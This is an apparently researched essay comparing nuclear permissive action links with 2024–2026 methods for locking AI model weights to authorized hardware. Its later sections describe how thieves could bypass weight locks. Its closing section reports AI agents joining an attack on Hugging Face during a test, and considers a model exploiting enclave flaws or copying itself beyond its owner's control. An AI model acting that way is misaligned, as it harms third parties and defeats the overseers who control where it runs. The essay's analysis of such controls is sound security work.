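The United States had reason to want locks on other countries' nuclear weapons as well as its own, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war just as an American officer could. American officials therefore publicized the idea early. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the new locks in a speech at the University of Michigan in December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered them for NATO weapons.

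### The approach to the Soviet Union

In 1971 the United States offered permissive action link technology to the Soviet Union while the two governments were negotiating limits on long-range missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. According to the U.S. Department of State, side discussions in the early sessions showed that both were worried about accidental war, and on 30 September they signed an agreement to reduce the risk. The department's account lists unauthorized action among the possible causes of a nuclear disaster, along with technical malfunction, human failure and a misinterpreted incident.

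The agreement commits each side to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use "as it deems necessary". It doesn't require a coded lock or give either side a right to inspect the other's safeguards, so the Soviet Union could honour it without accepting anything from the United States.

The Soviet Union developed a lock system similar to the American one. That it did so after the American offer is weak evidence that the offer was the cause, although the usual account links the two. Soviet leaders could see for themselves that officers with nuclear weapons might disobey, and they already kept many warheads away from the troops who would fire them. No public evidence suggests that the United States gave them a device or drawings.

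If the American approach helped, it probably did so by conveying the idea of putting a coded switch in the arming circuit. A competent weapons laboratory that knows a rival has done this can design its own switch. The same conversation would help it much less with building a barrier that disables the weapon when someone cuts into it.

### Britain and France

Britain was the easiest country for the United States to help, because Congress had changed the law in 1958 to let the two governments exchange information about weapon design. But Britain did not want its submarines to depend on a code from London, so it had little use for the American arrangement.

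France wanted American help with locks for its nuclear weapons, but American law made that help harder to give. In the early 1970s, scientists from the two countries got around the problem with "negative guidance". The French described the locks they were developing, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track, so the Americans could say they had not handed over a design.

This method can give away more than it seems to. A yes-or-no answer at best halves the number of designs left to consider, so twenty well-chosen questions can identify one design among 2^20, or about a million. Real conversations are less efficient, but an engineer who can build only a few prototypes still saves a lot of time if someone with a working lock tells him which ones not to build. The French also had to reveal parts of their own programme to get an answer, which a government would do only with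 a country it trusted.

American law probably restricted helping France and China with locks more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did, though the treaty is the legal obstacle people usually cite. American law keeps information about weapon design secret unless the government has an agreement that permits its release. The NPT, which came into force in 1970, forbids nuclear-weapon states to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. France and China count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty because both had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so neither rule, read plainly, forbids helping them with a lock.

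### China's request

Harold Agnew, who had proposed the original American lock, brought China's request for one to Washington. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. He had retired as director of Los Alamos and went as a private citizen. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, asked many questions about the American weapons programme, and requested help with PALs.

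The Department of Energy refused, saying that the NPT did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. This reading of the treaty was also doubtful, since China met the definition of a nuclear-weapon state even though it did not join until 1992. Officials may have read the treaty cautiously, or they may have preferred to give a legal reason rather than a political one.

Other accounts date China's request to the early 1990s and say that the Clinton administration refused because helping would reveal too much about American weapons. China may have asked twice. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes new Chinese overtures about weapon safety and security around 1994.

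Hecker and his colleagues concluded that year that Chinese designers had focused on making their weapons reliable. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, the property that an accidental explosion starting at any single point in the conventional explosive will not produce a significant nuclear yield. Their safety depended on careful handling. The Americans also guessed that Russia had by then helped China with PALs. If they were right, the American refusal had protected American secrets but had not kept locks from China.

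Hecker recommended that the two countries' weapons laboratories work together on subjects including weapon safety. The State Department limited the first stage to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and a group drawn from six government bodies supervised the contacts. The laboratories hoped that success in these areas would create enough trust to discuss the weapons themselves. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists held a joint demonstration in Beijing of a system for securing nuclear materials.

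In January 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in a classified report that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The resulting scandal ended the exchange. Hecker rejects the common American belief that China's programme succeeded mainly through theft, though he is defending a policy he helped make.

Hecker's own account also shows why officials were cautious. While his delegation was visiting China's weapons laboratory in October 1994, the laboratory tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur without his knowledge. Hecker cites later research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads. Those warheads eventually allowed China to put several on one missile. The scientists who wanted American advice on safety were also designing better weapons, and advice on fitting a lock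 into a small warhead could have helped them with both.

### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, more than thirty years too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The treaty's ban on assistance therefore applied much more clearly to Pakistan than to China. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists or sympathetic insiders might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They considered sharing PAL technology but decided that the law did not allow it.

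The United States instead spent about $100 million on a secret programme, which *The New York Times* disclosed in November 2007. The programme supplied Pakistan with helicopters, night-vision equipment and nuclear detectors, and trained Pakistani personnel to prevent theft. None of this required either country to show the other the inside of its warheads.

Pakistani officials also objected to American locks because they feared that the United States would hide a "kill switch" in them and use it to disable Pakistan's weapons. The fear was reasonable whether or not anyone in Washington had such a plan. Some American locks already accepted disabling codes, and a buyer could not easily prove that the designer had kept no extra code.

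A buyer could check that his own codes work, but he could not search for hidden ones, because the lock's protections against thieves would also hinder him. A handful of wrong entries would disable the weapon, and cutting the lock open to inspect it might set off the tamper response.

He could avoid the problem by building the lock himself from a design he fully understood, but the Americans would then have to explain the design. An advanced lock sits deep inside the weapon, and whoever installs it has to know where the arming circuits run, how much room there is, and which signals the weapon uses. If American engineers installed it, they would learn how Pakistan's weapons worked. Teaching Pakistani engineers to install it would reveal how the United States protected its own weapons, and perhaps how to get past that protection.

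Pakistan reportedly developed its own version of the PAL. American defence officials said in 2007 that they believed its arsenal was well secured, but outsiders cannot check how good the locks are or how many weapons have them.

### Whether complexity decides what a state can share

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in 2024 that a safety device's technical features, above all its complexity, affect whether one state can share it with another. Engineers can learn the principle of a simple device from a speech or short briefing. A complex device depends on practical knowledge that they gain by working on it and cannot fully write down, so specialists from the two countries need long, close contact. That contact requires trust and exposes more secrets. His cases are American dealings with the Soviet Union and Russia, China and Pakistan.

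The engineering history fits his argument well. The United States lost almost nothing by describing the simple locks of 1962 in a speech. The best PALs of the 1990s responded to tampering, and China could not have reproduced them from a speech.

The American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005, long enough for their scientists to get to know one another. They mostly shared procedures and general techniques and kept specific weapon designs out of the discussion. Leaving the designs out let them cooperate on a sensitive subject, but it also suggests that years of contact did not make either side willing to share everything.

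The Chinese case is harder to explain by complexity alone, because the technology was no more complex in January 1999 than when the two sides held their demonstration seven months earlier. The Cox report had made it politically riskier to be seen cooperating. In 1982 the Department of Energy had given a legal reason for refusing, and Hecker does not mention any attempt to find a simpler lock that the department could safely share. An old three-digit mechanical lock would have revealed very little, and Agnew would presumably have thought it better than nothing.

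With Pakistan, the risk of proliferation is at least as good an explanation as Ding's. If the United States had helped with locks, it could have seemed to accept an arsenal it had tried to prevent. The locks could also have made the weapons easier to deploy, as PALs had for American forces in Europe. Helicopters avoided these objections because they were easy to hand over, revealed no weapon design and did not make a warhead more useful. The choice of helicopters therefore fits Ding's explanation and its rivals equally well.

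France is a better comparison. It received help with locks in the early 1970s, about a decade before China asked Agnew for the same thing. The technology was probably not very different, and the treaty treated the two countries alike. But France was an ally, if a difficult one, and American officials looked for a way around the legal obstacle. Complexity seems to make a lock harder to share, but the political relationship seems to matter more in a government's decision to share it.

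### Ukraine, 1991 to 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Moscow still operated the controls. VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2023), an account of a book launch at a Vienna research centre, describes nearly 30,000 Soviet nuclear weapons spread across four new states. Ukraine's share included about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers and several thousand short-range weapons.

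The historian Mariana Budjeryn spent a decade studying what happened to these weapons. According to *Inheriting the Bomb*, the Arms Control Association's review of her book of the same name, Moscow had controlled nuclear weapons throughout the Soviet Union directly through a rigidly centralized command. Ukrainians under Soviet rule had lived beside the weapons "as if there were none".

Ukraine had technical expertise in long-range missiles. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24, one of the two types in Ukraine, and a design bureau in Kharkiv had developed missile guidance systems. Ukraine had less experience with the warheads, which Russian laboratories designed and maintained.

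#### What Kyiv could block

On 30 December 1991 the leaders of the former Soviet republics agreed in Minsk that the Russian president could decide to use nuclear weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moscow could still send the codes by itself, and the other three leaders had no part of the code to withhold.

Kyiv's power came from having the weapons and the troops on its soil. In 1992 it brought the missile troops under its own administration, so Moscow could no longer be certain that crews in Ukraine would obey an order that Kyiv opposed. Kyiv's best means of preventing a launch was to persuade or force those crews to disobey. It could also stop weapons from leaving, as it did in March 1992, when President Leonid Kravchuk suspended shipments of short-range weapons to Russia. The shipments resumed the following month.

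#### What Kyiv could not launch

The Washington Times (2023) writes that Ukraine never had independent operational command and control over the weapons. The Cato Institute reaches the same conclusion and quotes the official history by the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency. According to that history, "preplanned launch codes" stayed in the rocket army's underground command centres, and nobody denied that the authority to launch remained in Moscow.

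This quotation does not quite prove the point, because those command centres were in Ukraine. If the codes stored there were all that a crew needed, only obedience to Moscow would have prevented a launch, much as it was up to American Minuteman crews before 1977 to wait for an order. But specialists on the Soviet system describe a further unblocking code, which the General Staff in Moscow would send with the launch order. If they are right, Kyiv could have seized every code in the command centres and still lacked the one it needed from Moscow.

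The unblocking code for a long-range missile acted on the launch equipment, so it belonged to a launch-control lock, though many accounts say loosely that Russian-controlled PALs blocked the weapons. Some Soviet warheads apparently also had their own coded locks, which were PALs in the strict sense, but little about them is public. Many older short-range weapons probably had no coded lock. Officers from a special directorate of the Soviet defence ministry protected these by storing the warheads apart from the units that would use them.

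The lock's location mattered because Ukrainian engineers knew the missiles much better than the warheads. People who had built a missile might work out how to replace its launch controls, but a lock inside a warhead would have been harder to bypass, especially if a mistake could ruin the weapon.

The short-range weapons, which were the easiest to steal and probably the least well locked, left first. All of them had gone to Russia by early May 1992, despite Kravchuk's suspension. The last long-range warheads left in June 1996.

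#### How long taking control would have needed

A commonly repeated estimate is that Ukraine could have gained control of the long-range weapons in 12 to 18 months. Nobody is known to have attempted the work, so the estimate could be far off. Ukrainian engineers would have had to defeat or replace the codes. They would also have had to retarget the missiles, since Soviet planners had aimed them at the United States and Ukraine's main worry was Russia.

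Keeping an arsenal also takes more than the ability to launch a missile once. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing Budjeryn's research, says that Ukraine lacked much of the necessary command and support infrastructure and could not afford to build it, so keeping the weapons was "never an option". That is persuasive for the whole arsenal, but a government that wanted only a few usable warheads would have needed much less money and equipment.

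In January 1994, a little over two years after the Minsk agreement, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on terms for removing the warheads. That was longer than Ukraine was estimated to need to take control of them. If the estimate is roughly right, a Ukrainian government that had begun work at once would have defeated the locks before the deal was signed. The locks held because, as far as outsiders have been able to show, Kyiv never seriously tried to defeat them.

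Ukraine had several reasons not to take control of the weapons. Its leaders had promised to give them up as soon as the country became independent, though some later had doubts. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, the NPT's clear definitions of nuclear possession were the main obstacle to Ukraine's claim that it owned the weapons temporarily. The treaty had no category for a temporary owner. If Ukraine had taken control, other governments would have seen it as a new nuclear state breaking the rules, just when it needed their recognition and money.

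The locks also weakened any attempt by Ukraine to bluff with the weapons. A state with a doubtful arsenal may still frighten an enemy who isn't sure what it can do, but Russia, the country Ukraine most wanted to deter, had built the controls and knew how they worked.

The other governments used the time to make giving up the warheads more attractive than keeping them. Under the 1994 terms, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and the United States promised at least $175 million to help with dismantlement. Ukraine joined the NPT that December and received assurances about its security and borders, which Russia later broke. Since the Russian invasion, some commentators have argued that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. They are questioning how well Ukraine used its bargaining position. The locks did not affect how long the promises it got in return would last.

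### Incirlik, 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. The United States was storing nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base in the south. Outside analysts estimated that there were about 50 B61s, in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled the plotters' fighter jets. The coup collapsed the next day, and the Turkish authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off its outside electricity for several days.

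This was close to the danger that had worried Agnew and Chet Holifield in 1960. But the bombs were now much better protected, with vaults and the most advanced American locks. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach them.

Opinions differ widely on how long the locks would have held. Eric Schlosser, the historian of nuclear accidents, wrote that month that someone with the right tools and training could open a vault, remove a bomb and bypass its PAL within a few hours. In 1987, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver had reported much greater confidence in such locks. No public test supports either claim, and even Schlosser's assumes a thief with rare skills who has already got past the guards.

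If a bomb had been stolen, its lock would have had to hold until American or loyal Turkish forces recovered it. In July 2016 that would probably have taken hours or days, because the coup failed so quickly. If the coup had succeeded, a hostile government might have held the American bombs for months, with a whole country's engineers to work on them. A lock that was adequate for a few days could have been unreliable against months of such work.

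A PAL also doesn't prevent other uses of a captured bomb. The plotters could have blown one up with ordinary explosives and scattered its plutonium, or threatened to. They could also have held the bombs to discourage an American attack, and a government doing that might not need to detonate anything. The time the lock provided would help Washington only if it had a way to get the bombs back.

After the coup failed, the United States could have removed the bombs without rushing. The arguments for removal were familiar from 1960, as was the argument that withdrawal would signal distrust of an ally. Outside analysts believe the United States later reduced the number of bombs at Incirlik but left some there.

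## 2024 to 2026: locking model weights to authorized hardware

A company that installs its AI model on a customer's computers has a problem like the one the United States had at Incirlik, because someone else controls the site. The customer may want the model on its own premises to keep its data there, but the customer's administrators could then copy the weights, and the developer would probably never find out. By 2026 developers could buy a lock for the weights, and researchers had proposed several stronger ones.

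### A weights lock, step by step

NVIDIA, which designs most of the processors that train large models, publishes plans for locking model weights to authorized hardware. Its *Scope* describes the intended system, in which the developer delivers an encrypted model to the customer's machines, the customer cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot see the customer's data without permission.

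The developer first encrypts the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the developer then ships them with a hardened virtual machine, a self-contained software computer that will run on one of the customer's physical computers. Nobody can use this package yet, including anyone who copies it.

Fortanix, which sells key-management systems, keeps the decryption key in separate hardware, a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module, and describes this key as non-exportable. Since the customer's machine eventually receives a key, the stored key presumably encrypts a second key that is sent to the machine.

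The customer then starts the virtual machine, and remote attestation identifies the processors. As the software loads, the main processor computes a short digest of it, which would differ if anyone had altered the software, and signs the digest. The graphics processor (GPU), which does nearly all of the model's arithmetic, also supplies a signed report. A key-release service checks both reports against the developer's policy to decide whether to release the key. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, whoever operates the machines has no part in this decision.

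If the reports match, the service sends the key. Fortanix does this automatically, with "no human in the loop". A weapon's crew receives a code because someone has decided to use the weapon now, whereas any machine with the right configuration receives the key to a model, whatever the reason for starting it, unless the policy also requires a person's approval.

The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the trusted execution environment and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a measured speed of about 10 gigabytes a second for that link, so a 140-gigabyte model would take about 14 seconds to load before it could start answering questions.

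When the customer shuts down the virtual machine, the processor destroys the keys that encrypted its working memory, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The encrypted file remains on the disk, but the machine must pass attestation again to get the key and run the model.

### What is on sale

Products that perform all of these steps are sold under the name "confidential computing". NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support in the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of chips. Cohere, which develops language models, sells a service built on the same technology, mainly to assure customers that nobody else can read their questions. Protected GPUs are now commercially available, so the statement to the contrary in *OML* (Cheng, 2025), a set of slides on controlling models that anyone can download, is out of date.

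The protection slows models only slightly when engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured models answered about 1 to 3 per cent more slowly, some standard set-ups slowed by 30 to 40 per cent, and training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. The delay comes from communication with the GPU, not from its arithmetic. Sending the GPU a command takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5 because the command crosses an encrypted channel. In one synthetic test, a program that sent about 181 commands for each step of output ran 2.4 times slower with the protection on, but only 4 per cent slower when it bundled the commands together.

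Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection slows a model but did not test whether it works. In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) put the delay at 10 to 20 per cent and write that most models in service run without any such protection. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a delay of less than 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The figures differ partly because the tests used different chips and software. By 2026, the slowdown alone was no longer a good reason to leave a valuable model unprotected.

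Adoption has still been slow. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Implementing confidential computing came fourth in importance, in a list of things that still needed doing. (Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services.)

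The lock is strongest against someone who has broken in remotely or has an administrator's password. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends encrypting model weights while they are in use because attackers and insiders can eventually get past some of a server's ordinary defences.

This protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. Published descriptions disagree on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they are, while Jain and colleagues write that they are stored there unencrypted and that access controls keep other software out. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a region of GPU memory behind hardware firewalls, which fits the second account better.

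Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken hardware protections of this kind. The makers respond that they do not claim to stop such attacks. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Cohere calls both residual risks.

That answer is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own data centres. It is much less reasonable for a model on the premises of a customer or a foreign government, because engineers designed PALs to stop people who already had the weapon. Today's protected processors come close to meeting one of the four objectives Jerome Wiesner set out in 1962, which was to prevent unauthorized use by people with authorized access. Their makers do not claim to meet the hardest objective, which was to defeat an organized group or foreign power that has taken possession.

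### Proposals for stronger locks

Gekker and colleagues' list also includes, in eighth place, a "tamper-proof secure weight module", dedicated hardware that would guard weights as a hardware security module guards keys. Somebody still has to design and build it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a similar tamper-proof enclosure, which would hold the AI chip and a second processor to enforce rules on the chip. The device would encrypt weights before they left it, possibly so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. This enclosure, which is not yet a product, is the nearest equivalent to the barrier around a PAL.

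The lock on sale today is also applied only after training, when the developer encrypts a copy of the finished weights for the customer. The developer's own copy remains readable, so a thief can avoid the lock by stealing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips would encrypt the weights during training, so that even the developer would have no readable copy. Researchers could train and test a model but could not use it outside authorized machines unless an oversight body granted a key.

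Other proposals would lock the chip instead of the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each would let a chip do a set amount of computation. The chip would then shut down or slow down until its operator obtained a new licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a software update might add such licensing to existing chips, and that an operator could carry the licences on a drive to a machine with no internet connection.

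*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits through each chip. Each circuit would send out a fresh random number and allow an essential operation only if it had recently received an authorization in reply. The design uses permissions that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place.

A lock on a chip resembles the launch-control lock on a missile. The chip lock stops whoever has the chip from using it, but it doesn't protect weights that someone has copied in readable form and moved to other chips. The weights would need their own lock, just as a warhead removed from its missile would.

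*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using trusted execution environments to tie a model's weights to a single device, so that a customer who licensed the model could not move it to another machine. The paper presents this use of the environments as new. Researchers had tried other ways of tying models to particular hardware in 2024.

### Locks made from the hardware itself

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues looked for low-overhead locks that need neither a key service nor a trusted execution environment. They assumed that a thief has the locked weights and knows the model's design but lacks the authorized hardware. Most of the team work at Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge, and two work at Google DeepMind.

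Model weights can be tied to authorized hardware with a hard or soft lock. On the wrong hardware, a model with a hard lock should do no better than random guessing, while one with a soft lock still runs, but slowly or badly.

#### Soft locks

Soft locks exploit the shortcuts that companies use to run models cheaply. One is pruning, which sets a fraction of the weights to zero so that a chip with the right circuits can skip them. Another is to store the weights in a shorter number format. Chips differ in the shortcuts they support, so Clifford and colleagues trained models to work in one setting and fail in another. During this extra training, the computer minimized

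L = L_a + λ(ε − L_u)²

where L_a is the model's error in the authorized setting and L_u its error in the unauthorized one. The first term keeps the model accurate for its owner. The second pushes the thief's error towards a target, ε, and λ sets how much that matters. The researchers used λ = 1 and ε = 5. On the usual measure of error, pure guessing among ten categories scores about 2.3, so they were aiming for answers worse than guesses.

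The table gives some of their results, with one hard lock for comparison. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are small image classifiers, and BERT is an older language model.

| Lock | Model and task | Accuracy, authorized | Accuracy, unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, against pruning half the weights | ResNet50, images in 10 categories | 94% | 10% |
| Soft, against pruning half the weights | ResNet18, images in 100 categories | 76% | 1% |
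| Soft, against pruning 5% of the weights | BERT, positive or negative reviews | 92% | 49% |
| Soft, 32-bit numbers allowed, 8-bit floating-point numbers blocked | ResNet18 | 90% | 25% |
| Soft, 8-bit integers allowed, 8-bit floating-point numbers blocked | ResNet18 | 47% | 41% |
| Hard, with a hardware fingerprint | ResNet18, images in 10 categories | 95.4% | 10% |

The locks against pruning reduced the models to guessing and barely lowered the owner's accuracy. The lock between two 8-bit formats failed, apparently because the formats represent the weights too similarly. It cut the owner's accuracy from 88 to 47 per cent, and the thief's accuracy was only 6 percentage points lower than the owner's.

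A thief can try to get around a soft lock in several ways. He can retrain the model if he has suitable data. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy in about five passes through the data with locks set for pruning half the weights, but it worked less well with locks set for lighter pruning. Adding random noise to the weights takes much less computation and sometimes helped a good deal. He can also imitate the authorized setting in software, which slows the model. When Clifford and colleagues did this with a language model with 2.7 billion weights, it processed about 2,470 tokens (fragments of text) a second instead of 4,690. A thief could make up for the lost speed by using about twice as many chips.

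#### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a fingerprint, a number that the authorized hardware produces and other hardware should not. The owner stores only the scrambled version, and the authorized device unscrambles it while loading the model. The test model kept its full accuracy of 95.4 per cent with the right fingerprint, but scored 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, with any other.

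The lock's strength depends on how hard the fingerprint is to guess. Clifford and colleagues made one by counting the clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The count has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. On their small model, testing every value would take one processor between 4 and 33 days, depending on the scrambling method, and a hundred processors could finish within hours. The fingerprint also identifies a type of chip rather than a single chip, so a thief could buy the right card. Two different NVIDIA graphics cards gave the same count. A thief could also start with the values the paper prints for eight devices.

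A better fingerprint comes from the state of a chip's memory when the chip is switched on, which varies between chips because of tiny manufacturing differences. It can supply more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. But Clifford and colleagues noted on a poster in April 2025 that the chip's firmware lacks the support this method needs. As a result, nobody can yet install a hard lock that is secure against guessing on ordinary GPUs.

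The most original part of the work makes wrong keys harder to recognize. A file decrypted with the wrong key normally looks like random noise, with all values equally common. Real weights mostly cluster around zero, so a thief can rule out a wrong key with a quick statistical test. Clifford and colleagues reshaped the weights before encrypting them so that every wrong key also produces a plausible cluster. The thief has to run each candidate model on test data to see whether it works. For a large model that would be slow and expensive, while the owner pays nothing extra each time he uses the model.

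The lock added 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time to loading the small test model, and this added time grows in proportion to the number of weights. The same unoptimized code would add roughly half an hour to five hours for a model with 70 billion weights. Once the model is loaded, the lock does not slow it down.

Clifford and colleagues write that none of their mechanisms provides security alone and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. They exclude thieves who have the authorized hardware, because such a thief can simply run the model. Most of their tests used models thousands of times smaller than the ones a government would worry about. The work shows that a lock can be built into the weights without hurting the model's owner, and that a low-overhead lock of this kind deters casual theft but would not stop a well-equipped thief.

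### Copying and guessing

Many of the differences between a PAL and a weights lock begin with the fact that a model is a file.

A lock that only delays a thief is much less useful on a model than on a nuclear weapon, which troops may recover. An American custodian in Europe could count his weapons every morning, but the owner of a model may never notice that a thief has copied it. The thief can also hide a thousand copies in different countries, and nobody can recall them. A thief with encrypted weights can keep trying to defeat the lock until the model is too old to be worth running, whereas Ukraine had about two years in which it might have tried to defeat the locks on the missiles on its soil.

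He can also get around a limit on tries by using another copy or writing his own program without the limit. At a billion guesses a second, he would try every possible 12-digit code in about 17 minutes.

The weights lock must rely on long random keys instead. At the same rate, trying every 256-bit key would take about 4 × 10^60 years. A computer can enter such a key instantly and without error, which no soldier could reliably do under fire. The weights lock is therefore much harder to open by guessing than any PAL.

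Changing the key protects a model less than changing the code protects a weapon. Once a unit changes a warhead's code, the old code no longer works. A model's owner can encrypt new copies under a new key, but the old key still decrypts every old copy, so one leaked key permanently exposes all the copies that share it.

Encrypting each customer's copy under a different key would do little to limit the damage if the copies contain the same weights, because a thief who decrypts any one of them gets the whole model.

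### Going around the lock

Since guessing the key is hopeless, an attacker will look for a bypass. Steven Bellovin took a rule from the literature on weapons: the vital secret should not be inside the locked device. A weights lock follows this rule until the model starts, because the decryption key is kept elsewhere. But the key holder relies on a signed report when releasing the key, and the secret used to sign that report is inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discussing a related use of such secrets, says it is unclear whether current chips could protect them from a physical attack. An attacker who extracted the signing secret might be able to make an unapproved machine look approved.

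An attacker could also practise on commercially available AI processors. He could buy several, learn from his mistakes on machines that contain nothing valuable, and only then attack the one that holds the model. Almost nobody outside a few governments has a spare warhead to experiment on, and a modern PAL might ruin it at the first mistake.

A tamper response could erase the keys in one device or disable its chip. That would make each attempt at theft more expensive, but it could not stop the theft for good, as it might with a bomb, because the encrypted file would survive elsewhere and the attacker could try again on his other chips. It would stop him only if he had a single approved machine and no way to get the key released to another.

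Designers could make the tamper protection around an AI processor much more sensitive than the protection around a warhead, because triggering it by accident does less harm. An accidental tamper response puts a warhead out of service, but if a chip erases its keys by mistake, the owner can load another copy of the model onto another chip.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a range of ways to bind weights to hardware. In the most physical, the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the silicon of a chip. An owner could count such chips and recall them, and a tamper response could destroy the only copy a thief had. But the owner would need new chips whenever he improved the model, and a thief could still copy the manufacturer's own file of the weights unless the manufacturer destroyed it.

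### A lock that stays open

A bomb's crew enters the code shortly before the weapon's single use, but a model has to stay decrypted for as long as it is in service. Jain and colleagues point out that a GPU loads the weights once and then reads them for every piece of text it produces, and the same copy may answer millions of requests. Encrypting the stored file does not protect the decrypted weights in the running machine during those weeks or months of service, so only the barrier around the processor and its memory keeps a thief from taking them.

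The nearest nuclear equivalent to model weights decrypted for use is a bomb on an alert aircraft with its PAL already open. Strategic Air Command accepted that state because guards and a cockpit lock still protected the bomb. An AI company that relies on confidential computing decrypts its weights every day to run the model, so the technology's known weakness against physical attack is more serious than the strength of the encryption might suggest.

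Expiring licences could limit how long the model stays usable. They would also fix a weakness in nuclear codes. Bruce Blair and his colleagues pointed out that once a president releases a code, it keeps working even if he changes his mind. A chip that needs a new authorization every hour would stop within an hour of its owner deciding to withhold one.

The owner would then depend on the licences arriving, which is a new form of the always/never problem. Fortanix's key service does not release a key if the customer's software differs even slightly from the approved version, so a careless update could keep a hospital from restarting a model it has paid for. A failure at the key service would block restarts for every customer at once, much as General Lemnitzer feared that the loss of a headquarters would disarm his troops. Models already running would continue under the locks now on sale, but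 with short licences they would stop too.

Cheng argues that someone who can query a model without limit can eventually reconstruct what it does from its answers, however well the weights are locked, and that owners therefore have to limit the number of queries. Otherwise, a licensed customer might obtain a working imitation without attacking the lock. Nuclear weapons do not have this weakness, because observing a detonation does not show how to build one.

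Computing on weights without ever decrypting them would protect them during use as well as in storage, and it would not depend on trusting a chip. Cheng estimates that this would take about 1,000 times as much computation as running the model normally.

### What a thief gets, and what he can get elsewhere

Encryption clearly leaves a thief with less of value than a PAL does. A stolen warhead still yields fissile material even if its PAL is never unlocked, whereas encrypted weights without the key are several gigabytes of apparently random data. The thief can only keep them in case the key leaks or someone finds a flaw in the encryption.

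A rival who wants a similar model, however, can train his own instead of stealing one. He may also be able to download one, because some developers publish their weights. A lock on a competitor's model prevents neither. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, as the scarce ingredient that governments can hope to control. If that is right, a weights lock does most to stop people who have enough chips to run a leading model but too few to train one, since running a model takes far fewer.

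PALs had a similar limit. They kept Turkish officers or terrorists from using an American bomb but could not have kept the Soviet Union from building its own. But the advantage that a PAL protects lasts longer, because making fissile material is still difficult eighty years after the first bomb, whereas a model that leads the field may be ordinary a year or two later. A lock on a model therefore protects a lead that shrinks as competitors improve, and its value depends on how fast they are catching up.

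### A bomb cannot act by itself

According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers. A PAL prevents unauthorized people from using a weapon that will otherwise sit in its vault for decades, but a model can take harmful actions after an authorized person has started it. For example, OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The research group METR counted about 700 of them.

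A weights lock does not prevent a model from misbehaving, because attestation establishes only that an approved model is running on an approved machine. The barrier around the processor is also designed to block access from outside. NVIDIA warns that its design does not protect against flaws in the software that runs inside the trusted execution environment. A model that exploited such a flaw would already be inside the barrier with its own readable weights.

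The lock might still limit where a misbehaving model could run. If the model copied only its encrypted file to another computer, the copy could not run there without a key. The owner could also refuse to release the key the next time someone tried to start the model. To stop a copy that was already running, the owner would have to switch off the machine, which may be impossible if it belongs to someone else, or wait for a licence to expire.

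## 2024 to 2026: who would hold the keys to a locked model

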